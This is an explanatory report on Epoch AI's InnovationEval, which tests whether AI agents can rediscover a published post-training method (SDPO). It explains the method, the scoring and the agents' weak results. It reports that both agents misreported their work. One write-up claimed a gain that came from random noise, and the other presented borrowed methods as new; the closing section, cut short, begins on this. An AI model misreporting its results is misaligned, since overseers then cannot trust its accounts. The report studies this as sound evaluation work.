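# Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents can match new AI research

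## What Epoch AI tested, and the ideas needed to follow it

InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can invent a new technique for training AI, doing all the work itself from first idea to write-up. The research institute Epoch AI published the first results on 9 October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, performed with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-made technique, after the researchers corrected for Sol's slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models described their work misleadingly.

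In Epoch AI's main test, two AI models each had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Neither had seen the research paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, so the test was not about reproducing it. Epoch AI used SDPO only afterwards, as the standard of comparison. Follow-up tests were closer to reproduction, because the models either remembered the SDPO paper or were given its text. The models fell short there too. Failing to build a method from a full description shows a problem with execution, while failing to invent one may also come from a lack of ideas or of the judgement to drop an unpromising experiment.

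Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading and what drives it. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models, and became a formal organisation after a 2022 paper on the growth of computing power in AI training, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. It also builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The best known is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also discloses contracts with government agencies and with large AI companies such as Google. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath. OpenAI also made one of the two models in the main test, but its partnership with Epoch AI is unlikely to explain the result, which OpenAI probably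 didn't want.

### The terms of the test

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output, decides what to try next and carries on, sometimes for many hours. In InnovationEval, the agents wrote code and ran experiments on AI chips. Epoch AI blocked their internet access, so they could not look up what other researchers had done since their training ended.

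The task was in post-training. A company first puts a language model through one very large training run on text, which gives it broad knowledge but little ability to use it helpfully. Post-training is the further training that improves the model's skills or behaviour. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* describes it as the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, through fine-tuning (more training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and the selection of data. Post-training experiments need far less computing power than the first training run, so an institute without its own data centre can run them.

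Each agent could use 3,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, so a single chip would take 125 days to use them all, and a hundred chips would take 30 hours. This limit helps make the task resemble research. An agent that uses its hours on poor ideas has fewer left for good ones, so choosing experiments well matters as much as running them properly.

The baseline is the existing method whose score a new method has to beat. How good it is matters a great deal, because almost any change will improve on a careless starting point, and Epoch AI chose a strong one. The baseline also sets the zero of the scale on which the results appear. The share of gains is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the human method's improvement over it:

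share of gains = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (human method's score − baseline score)

As a hypothetical example, if the baseline scores 60 and the human method scores 70, an agent that reaches 61.5 has made 15% of the gains. An agent that reaches 70 has made 100%, and one that scores above 70 has made more than 100%.

In InnovationEval, 100% stands for what one human paper achieved, but similar-looking percentages from other tests can mean something else. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 AI research tasks from the company Scale and measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the best possible score an agent closes. In its example, the baseline solves 11% of the problems and an agent solves 74%, so the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71% of the gap. An agent can match the best human work on such a task and still score well below 100%.

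### Improving a score, reproducing a method, rediscovering one

Epoch AI tested its agents on rediscovery, which differs from optimisation and reproduction. Suppose a bakery judges its bread by how high the loaf rises. Optimisation means improving a given score, so the baker starts with the house recipe and adjusts the yeast, the oven and the resting time to make the loaf taller. In reproduction, the baker has a rival's published recipe and tries to bake a loaf as tall as the rival's. In rediscovery, the rival has found a new way of handling dough that the baker has never heard of. The baker is given the house recipe, a kitchen and an instruction to invent a better method, and the finished loaf is compared with the rival's.

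Agents had become very good at optimisation by the time of the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that the company repeats with every model release. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself. The agent gets a speed measurement soon after every attempt, which helps it decide what to try next.

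AI systems have improved almost as fast at reproducing published results, at least when they can rerun the original code. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything to confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The follow-up test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper was closer to building a method from its description, which is much harder than rerunning someone else's code.

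In a rediscovery test, the agent has a score to aim at but isn't told which kind of change might raise it, and a promising idea may look bad for several experiments before the agent gets the details right. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research ability stick to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that good results on them have fed speculation about imminent self-improvement. This criticism partly applies to InnovationEval, which also produces a numerical score, but InnovationEval leaves much more of the research to the agent.

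An agent's failure is easier to interpret on a problem that people have already solved, because an open problem may have no solution within reach. With SDPO, human researchers had shown that a better method existed and how much better it was. But this kind of test is useful only for a limited time, because it works only on models whose training data stops before the paper appeared. Epoch AI had barely finished its runs when companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper.

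An agent can also shift from rediscovery to optimisation during a task. It can try to invent a method, fail, and go back to making small gains in the score by other means. A judge can't tell this from the score alone. For example, an agent could run the same method many times and submit the best result, which would raise the score without any new method. Owen and Bye therefore went through the agents' work and counted only the improvement that came from within the task they had set.

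### Automation, acceleration and self-improvement

Inventing techniques is one part of AI research. Epoch AI has listed the work done in leading laboratories, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses that list to sort what OpenAI's own agents do. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating them. Automation of AI research, in the strict sense, means that AI does all six phases without people. Acceleration means that research progresses faster because AI helps human researchers. A laboratory where agents write most of the code, but people choose every project and judge every result, can be greatly accelerated without being automated in this sense.

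Some people use these terms differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "automated AI R&D" (research and development) for any use of AI that speeds up the work. It reserves "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. So a claim that a company is automating its research may mean that its staff have good AI coding tools, or that the company hopes AI will soon do the research without them.

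InnovationEval covers most of the six phases. The agents came up with the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments, and analysed and wrote up the results. People had already chosen the topic, post-training, and decided what would count as success. If an agent had matched SDPO, Epoch AI would have shown that AI can carry one research project from idea to result, which is necessary but not sufficient for full automation.

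Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. AI as Normal Technology uses the term more loosely, for the automation of AI research by agents.

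Recursive self-improvement differs from ordinary progress because it is a loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) explains that a system's gains must make it better at producing further gains, and that repeated optimisation is not enough. An agent that speeds up the same piece of training code ten times has improved the code, but is no better at the job than when it began. Even full automation would not guarantee runaway growth. Toner and colleagues say the explosive scenario requires that no persistent bottleneck gets in the way. Computing power could be one, since a thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same chips.

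### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the autumn of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was making strong progress towards its March 2028 goal, an automated AI researcher. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions.

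In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, followed on 4 June and is more cautious about dates. It says recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

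Both companies attach warnings to the plan. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic, in a statement highlighted by Scientific American, said the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern that apply well before any intelligence explosion. As AI does more of the research, people will understand and oversee less of it. Faster research will also leave people outside the laboratories less time to react to the results.

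Outsiders have had little evidence for judging how near any of this is. The January 2026 workshop report found the existing evidence, including benchmarks, too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all the public information about what happens inside the companies is information they chose to release. Epoch AI's test added outside evidence about one of OpenAI's own models, 33 days after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI's result is compatible with that announcement, because OpenAI's intern takes on tasks that a person has already defined and may step in to correct, while the agents in InnovationEval had to work out for themselves what was worth trying.

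## The human result the agents had to match

SDPO changes how a language model learns from its failed answers. In the usual method, a model that gets a question wrong receives a zero and no indication of where the mistake was. SDPO gives the model an error message or a correct solution, then uses the model itself to locate the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) describes the method. Eleven researchers, nine of them at ETH Zurich, wrote the paper.

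### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model answers a question, and the program gives the answer a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a good solution for the model to copy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of methods like SDPO, describes this kind of training as the dominant way of giving language models reasoning ability since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

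Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets a score called its advantage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, give the formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as:

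advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the rewards' spread around the mean, is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If three answers had been right, each right answer would have got only 0.58, so GRPO gives the most weight to right answers when they are rare.

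A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one. It applies the same advantage to every token of the answer. If one of the three wrong answers is a 500-token calculation that is correct for 480 tokens and then drops a minus sign, all 500 tokens get −0.58, so GRPO penalizes the correct steps as much as the error. Over many answers this partly evens out, because correct steps also appear in right answers, but it makes learning slow.

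GRPO also learns nothing from a question when all the answers fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This happens most on hard questions, where the model has the most to learn.

Distillation is an older way to get a more detailed signal. A weaker model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token, so the student gets guidance at every position in the text. But this requires a stronger model, and a developer trying to build the strongest model in the world doesn't have one.

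### How SDPO finds the mistake

SDPO gets its teacher by giving the student more information. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, as in GRPO.
2. A checking program runs each answer and returns feedback. For code, this may be an error message with a line number. If another answer in the group was right, that answer can serve as the feedback.
3. The training program builds a longer prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. It puts the model's original answer after this prompt, and the same model calculates how probable each token of that answer is now. The model writes nothing new in this step.
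4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards the ones it gives with the feedback.

The model without the feedback is the student, and the same model with the feedback is the "self-teacher". The self-teacher has no more skill than the student, only more information. It is like a person who couldn't solve a puzzle but may see where they went wrong after reading the solution.

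SDPO's loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, adds up the disagreement between the two at every position t of the answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback and y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer before position t. The student's probabilities are p and the self-teacher's are q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

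KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log( p(v) ÷ q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two sets match. Training treats q as fixed, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher match the student instead of using the feedback.

In an example from the paper, the model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Its code counts up to and including n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's counting command stops one short of the number it is given, so the error is the "+ 1" after the n. The probabilities here are made up for illustration. Suppose that, just after the n, the student gives "+" a probability of 0.6, a closing bracket 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. With the feedback in the prompt, "+" falls to 0.1, the bracket rises to 0.6 and the rest rise to 0.3.

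Hübotter and colleagues show that SDPO has an advantage for each possible token, where GRPO has one for each answer. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability divided by the student's. For "+", this is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or −1.79. For the bracket, it is log(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or 0.69. Training therefore makes "+" less likely at this position and the bracket more likely. The position adds 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.1 × 1.10, or about 0.76, to the loss. At the start of the function, the feedback changes nothing, so the two sets of probabilities agree and the advantages are close to zero. GRPO would have given those opening tokens the same negative advantage as the "+".

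SDPO can also learn from a question when every answer to it failed, as long as the checking program returns text. If the program returns only a 0, SDPO needs at least one right answer in the group, because otherwise it has nothing extra to give the self-teacher.

SDPO differs from GRPO only in its advantages, so a programmer can adapt existing GRPO code with small changes. The self-teacher is the model in training, so it changes as the student changes, and the two can drift off together. To limit this, Hübotter and colleagues make the teacher change more slowly, for example by using a running average of the student's recent versions. To save memory, they compare only the student's most likely tokens individually at each position (100 of them in the science experiments) and group the rest.

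### What the experiments found

The first experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Olmo3-7B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. The tasks were undergraduate-level science questions in four subjects and a test of tool use, in which the model has to turn a user's request into the correct command. The checking program returned no text, so the self-teacher saw only right answers from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with a strengthened version of GRPO and reported the best accuracy that each reached within five hours of training, in per cent:

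| Task | Qwen3-8B with GRPO | Qwen3-8B with SDPO | Olmo3-7B with GRPO | Olmo3-7B with SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons, and the paper reports overall averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Much of that lead comes from chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO was 23 points ahead. That gap is partly due to the training settings, because each method had to use one group of settings for all tasks. When the researchers tuned the settings for each task separately, GRPO reached 67.7% on chemistry and the gap shrank to about 12 points. SDPO still matched GRPO's five-hour chemistry result in 50 minutes.

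SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait I'm going in circles" and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model used 764 tokens and chose the right one.

The second set of experiments gave SDPO the text feedback it was designed for. Qwen3-8B attempted the 131 programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6, and the checking program returned error messages and failed tests. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many answers to reach GRPO's final score. The paper also notes that 48.8% is above the 40.5% that Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored on the public leaderboard. That comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B trained on the same 131 problems it was tested on, with half of the test cases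 held back. The GRPO version trained on the same problems, so comparing it with SDPO is fairer.

SDPO differs from GRPO in using feedback and in giving each token its own advantage. To test how much each difference contributes, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even when it isn't used to judge tokens individually. Restoring the separate advantages raised the score further. The kind of feedback also mattered. At an early checkpoint, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct answers alone and 48.3% with both.

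A third experiment trained the model on one hard problem at a time until it found a solution. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for plain repeated sampling. The paper's headline figure of three times fewer attempts applies only to the number needed to reach a 22% chance of success. Averaged over the nine problems, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling 2,180, a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, although this average counts every unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts. More surprisingly, on most of the 19 hard problems in the full experiment, the self-teacher (the model with feedback in its prompt) could not write a single correct solution, yet its token-by-token corrections eventually led the student to one.

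### The limits that the paper states

SDPO depends on how well a model can use information in its prompt. A weak model may read an error message without recognising which part of its answer caused the error, which makes its corrections mostly noise. In the programming experiments, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Hübotter and colleagues did not train any model with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results don't show whether the trend continues in the much larger models that leading companies build.

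SDPO also needs useful feedback, and may learn nothing or the wrong thing from a vague or misleading error message. Adding the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt alongside the feedback biased the self-teacher towards the same approach, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

According to the paper, SDPO requires little extra computation. Li and colleagues later timed both methods on Qwen3-8B and found that an SDPO step took 86 seconds during the first hour, compared with 71 for GRPO. Over ten hours, SDPO was faster, at 84 seconds per step compared with 92, because GRPO's answers are much longer and take more time to generate.

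### What later work changed or found wrong

SDPO can make a model worse at mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 14,000 maths problems and tested them on problems from other sources. SDPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on a 2024 competition exam by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

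Kim and colleagues trace the fall to the short, confident answers that had looked like one of SDPO's strengths. They gave the DeepSeek model 100 maths problems and counted words such as "wait" and "maybe". Its answers contained about 180 of these words on average without the solution, and about 9 with the full solution in its prompt. The self-teacher has the solution, so it expresses little doubt, and SDPO trains the student to write in the same way. But the student doesn't have the solution, and on an unfamiliar problem it often checks its work and changes its approach at the points where it expresses doubt.

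To test this explanation, the researchers trained a model with GRPO and penalised ten such words directly. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the damage. The rest may have other causes, or it may come from suppressing expressions of doubt that were not among the ten words.

The same mechanism helped in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. A model trained repeatedly on the same few kinds of problem can drop its hesitations without much loss. When the researchers varied the number of maths problems in training, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO on the training problems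 themselves.

SDPO lost its lead over GRPO when Li and colleagues repeated the science and tool-use experiments with Qwen3-8B and trained for ten hours. SDPO led by 64.8% to 61.8% on average after one hour, but GRPO was ahead after five hours and led by 74.0% to 71.1% after ten. SDPO's best scores had stopped improving by the fifth hour, and on some tasks its accuracy collapsed. In the original paper, SDPO was still ahead with the same model at five hours, by less than two points on average. The two groups used different chips, so five hours did not give them the same amount of training, but a lead that small is still not secure.

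According to Li and colleagues, part of the trouble comes from answers that were already right. SDPO compares one right answer with another and pushes the model from one towards the other, although neither is better. They also found that the self-teacher's predictions become less certain as training goes on. Their method, Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO), sends a failed answer to SDPO when there is a right answer or other feedback to show the self-teacher, and sends all other answers to GRPO. Early in training most answers fail, so many go to SDPO. As the model improves, a growing share goes to GRPO. SRPO also gives less weight to corrections where the self-teacher's predictions are uncertain. It averaged 77.4% after ten hours, higher than either SDPO or GRPO alone.

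*I-SDPO* (2026) restricts self-distillation further, to questions on which every answer in the group failed, and reports better final results than SRPO while using the self-teacher less. Together, SRPO and I-SDPO suggest that SDPO is most valuable where GRPO has little or nothing to learn from. Li, Li and colleagues' *MulFeRL* (2026) similarly gives the model written feedback only when all its answers fail, then has it try again. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths and science questions. SDPO averaged 38.8%, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%, and MulFeRL averaged 46.3%.

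*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained models in several stages on different data and found that SDPO lost much of its performance when the data changed, while GRPO generalised better. Changing the order of the stages only partly helped. The paper also found that no single speed for updating the self-teacher worked best everywhere. Kim and colleagues got better maths results from a self-teacher that never changed, whereas Hübotter and colleagues had got slightly better programming results from one that changed slowly.

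SDPO therefore has a clear advantage on fairly narrow tasks with useful feedback and limited training time, but its value as a general replacement for GRPO is much more doubtful. This limits its use as a yardstick, because the share of gains only makes sense on tasks where SDPO beats the baseline. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model did worse on the maths exam after SDPO training than before it, so an agent could have beaten SDPO without training the model at all.

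### How large an invention SDPO is

Most of SDPO's parts existed before. Hübotter and colleagues credit Charlie Snell and colleagues with proposing self-distillation in 2022. In their method, a model answers with extra text in its prompt, then learns to give the same answers without that text. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published a form of distillation in which the student model writes its own answers and a separate teacher model scores every token. Robert and Qader trace the idea of a teacher with extra information to work by Vapnik and Vashist in 2009. SDPO combines these ideas and takes the extra information from the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

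Siyan Zhao and colleagues independently proposed a nearly identical combination, On-Policy Self-Distillation, within days of SDPO. Their self-teacher is given a reference solution from the training data, whereas SDPO's is given an error message or one of the model's own right answers. Two groups had nearly the same idea in the same week, so it was probably within reach of anyone who knew the recent literature well. That makes SDPO a reasonable target for a test of rediscovery. If an agent's training data ended shortly before January 2026, it could have included nearly all the ingredients.

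The improvement was still large enough to matter to other researchers. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper, and Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works on this kind of self-distillation by August 2026. They also warn that small models' scores are fragile, and that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. This probably doesn't fully explain SDPO's gains, since its largest improvement over GRPO came with Olmo3-7B, which is not a Qwen model. SDPO is best described as a good new combination of known ideas rather than a new principle of learning.

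Finding it still took a lot of work. Jonas Hübotter conceived the project in the summer of 2025 and worked on it full-time until publication. Researchers from outside the team found an error in the first version of the formula for updating the model. Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Each science run took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours, so the 3,000 GPU-hours that Owen and Bye gave each agent would be enough for about 125 such runs on the same chips.

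The details were harder, because SDPO can fail badly when one of them is wrong. In the programming experiments, SDPO reached at most 36.1% when the self-teacher copied the student after every update, and training eventually broke down. With a self-teacher that changed slowly, SDPO reached 49.3%. GRPO, the existing method, scored 41.2%. A researcher who had the right idea but tried the simplest version first would have seen it score below GRPO, and could easily have dropped it.

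## How the test was run and what the agents scored

Epoch AI's two agents had to look for an improvement like SDPO without knowing that anyone had found one. Owen and Bye let each agent work until it succeeded or gave up.

### From the choice of paper to the review

Epoch AI first needed a paper that was missing from the models' training data. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended and about five months before the model's release. R&D World reported that OpenAI released Sol to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June. SDPO could also be tested within the agents' budget.

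Each agent began with an existing codebase, so it could work on ideas without building a whole training system. It also had a strong baseline to beat. An agent can beat a weaker baseline without any new idea, as one of the SDPO paper's chemistry experiments illustrates. In that experiment, GRPO scored 56.7% with settings shared across all tasks and 67.7% with settings tuned for chemistry, while SDPO scored 80.0%. An agent that only tuned GRPO's settings would have achieved 47% of SDPO's gain over the untuned version (11 of 23.3 points), but none of its gain over the tuned version.

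Epoch AI then instructed each agent to develop a novel post-training technique that would score better than the baseline. Each agent had to choose what to change, such as the rewards, the selection of questions or the formula that turns rewards into updates. An agent could beat the baseline by one point and still score far below SDPO.

Random variation reduces the number of ideas an agent can test with its budget of 3,000 GPU-hours. Two runs of the same method usually end with slightly different scores, so a careful researcher repeats a run several times before trusting a small gain. If a run takes 24 GPU-hours, as in the SDPO paper's science experiments, an agent could test about 40 ideas, with three runs for each idea and three for the baseline.

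Owen and Bye say the computing cost thousands of dollars. That is little compared with the human effort behind SDPO, so the test doesn't show what an agent could do with the same resources as the human team. But a shortage of GPU-hours was probably not the main problem, since both agents used some of theirs to repeat nearly identical training runs.

The ban on internet access took away a useful tool, since human researchers normally read other people's work throughout a project, but it may have mattered less than one would expect. The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, and Prime Intellect suspected that they were focusing too much on code changes others had already proposed. It removed internet access for the next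 round, which included both Fable 5 and Sol, but the agents' most successful techniques still resembled published methods. A model learns a large part of the published literature in training, so it can imitate existing work without looking it up.

At the end, each agent submitted its technique with a write-up. Owen and Bye compared the write-ups with the transcripts, which record the agents' reasoning and actions. They had to check every result themselves because the write-ups were unreliable.

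### How the scoring works

Epoch AI reported the agent's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement. Suppose the baseline scores 40, SDPO scores 50 and the agent's method scores 43.5. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the percentages that Epoch AI reported for Sol. SDPO gains 10 points and the agent gains 3.5, so the agent's share is 35%.

Now suppose that the baseline and SDPO each train for ten hours, while the agent's method needs fifteen hours to complete the same number of training steps. After ten hours it has reached only 42.5. The reviewers then find that one more point came from something outside the task, such as repeating a run and keeping the best result. They remove that point too:

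| Invented example | Agent's score | Gain over baseline | Share of SDPO's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all training steps | 43.5 | 3.5 | 35% |
| After the same running time | 42.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| After removing gains from outside the task | 41.5 | 1.5 | 15% |

The middle row is there only to show the two corrections separately. Owen and Bye's 15% figure includes both, and the real effect of each may have been quite different.

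The comparison uses wall-clock time, the hours that pass while the training runs. Without such a rule, an agent could improve its score just by training for longer. In Li and colleagues' experiments with SDPO and GRPO, GRPO's average rose by 12.2 points between the first hour and the tenth with no change of method, about four times SDPO's 3-point lead at one hour.

The tester also has to choose a sensible time to compare the methods. In the same experiments, GRPO overtook SDPO and led by 74.0% to 71.1% after ten hours. With GRPO as the baseline, an agent that scored 75% at that point would beat both methods but get a share of −34%, because SDPO's gain over GRPO would be negative.

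A small lead is also a problem because it magnifies chance differences. When SDPO leads by 10 points, as in the invented example, one point gained by luck adds 10 percentage points to the agent's share. If SDPO led by 3 points, the same luck would add 33.

Wall-clock comparisons penalise slow code as well as slow methods. An agent might implement a good idea inefficiently, and an engineer might later double the code's speed. Until then, a company that pays for chips by the hour gets less from the technique, so the 15% figure is the better guide to what Sol's technique was worth in practice. The 35% figure is more relevant to how good a model the technique could eventually produce, but it is a generous estimate even of that.

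### What the two agents achieved

Of the two agents, only Sol improved on the baseline. Owen and Bye's generous assessment was that its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But the method made training significantly slower, and the part of it that fell within the task achieved only 15% of those gains at similar running times.

Sol probably got even that 15% without inventing anything. Owen and Bye think it copied earlier methods that it had access to. If they are right, Sol showed that known methods could improve the baseline somewhat. That is useful, and human researchers do it all the time, but it isn't what the test was meant to measure. In the made-up example, adding those methods to the baseline would raise it from 40 to 41.5. Sol's share would then fall to zero, while SDPO would still be 8.5 points ahead. The 15% therefore measures how well Sol's training worked, not how much of the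 idea behind SDPO it found.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Its write-up reported a gain, but that gain came from random differences between runs.

Poor general computer skills probably don't explain either result. R&D World reported that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on practical command-line work, compared with 88.0 for OpenAI's previous model. Running training experiments involves a lot of command-line work, although the benchmark consists of defined tasks.

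In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, performed far better than the rest. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Epoch AI's task required the same skills, yet Fable 5 finished behind Sol there. One likely reason is that the speedrun rewards any saving in training steps, including a series of small ones from familiar techniques, so a careful experimenter can do well without a new idea. Sol's lead in Epoch AI's test is also small and seems to come from copied methods, so it is weak evidence that Sol is the better researcher.

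### What counts as a new method

Epoch AI's agents needed techniques that were both novel and better than the best existing method. A well-known trick can bring a large gain, and a new method may bring none. The share of gains measures only the improvement, so people had to judge how far each technique differed from earlier ones by reading what the agents had done.

Epoch AI asked for a technique that was new to the model, but not necessarily new to the world. This kind of novelty is harder to judge because AI companies rarely publish their full training data, so a reviewer can't look up what a model has already learned. The transcripts provide some evidence, since in places the models' reasoning showed that their methods came from existing work, which their write-ups barely acknowledged.

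A new combination of old parts is harder to judge. A rule against combinations would disqualify SDPO, the method Epoch AI chose as its standard. A reasonable rule would require the combination to achieve something its parts had not achieved before. Researchers usually check this by removing one part and measuring how far the score falls. SDPO's inventors did a version of this by averaging the advantages over each answer. The score dropped, which showed that judging tokens individually contributed to the gain.

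Owen and Bye criticize the agents for similar reasons. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little. If removing the supposedly new part of a method doesn't affect the score, the score is due to the old parts. The criticism of Sol is that its improvement seems to have come from old methods with nothing important added, not that it used old methods at all.

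An agent could also have matched SDPO's gains with a completely different method, and Epoch AI would have counted that as a success. The aim was an innovation comparable to the human one, so an agent did not need to guess the idea of a self-teacher. One such alternative, MulFeRL, did better than SDPO on maths and science questions. Accepting any method makes the test fairer, because two good researchers may well solve the same problem differently. But it also means an agent could match the gains with something less interesting, such as a lucky choice of settings, and a strong baseline only partly prevents this.

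Epoch AI compares scores at similar running times, so a method that wins only by using more time loses credit. Sol's slow method kept credit for the part of its gain that remained after this comparison. The rule is sensible for most purposes, but it can undervalue a slow method that eventually reaches scores no faster method can. Comparing the methods at several running times would reveal such a case. A method with slow training steps can still win at equal running times if the model learns enough from each step. During the first hour of Li and colleagues' experiments, an SDPO step took about a fifth longer than a GRPO step, but SDPO was ahead at the end of the hour.

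## How the agents misreported their results

Each agent's write-up gave the impression that the agent had invented a technique that worked, although according to Owen and Bye, neither write-up was directly untrue.

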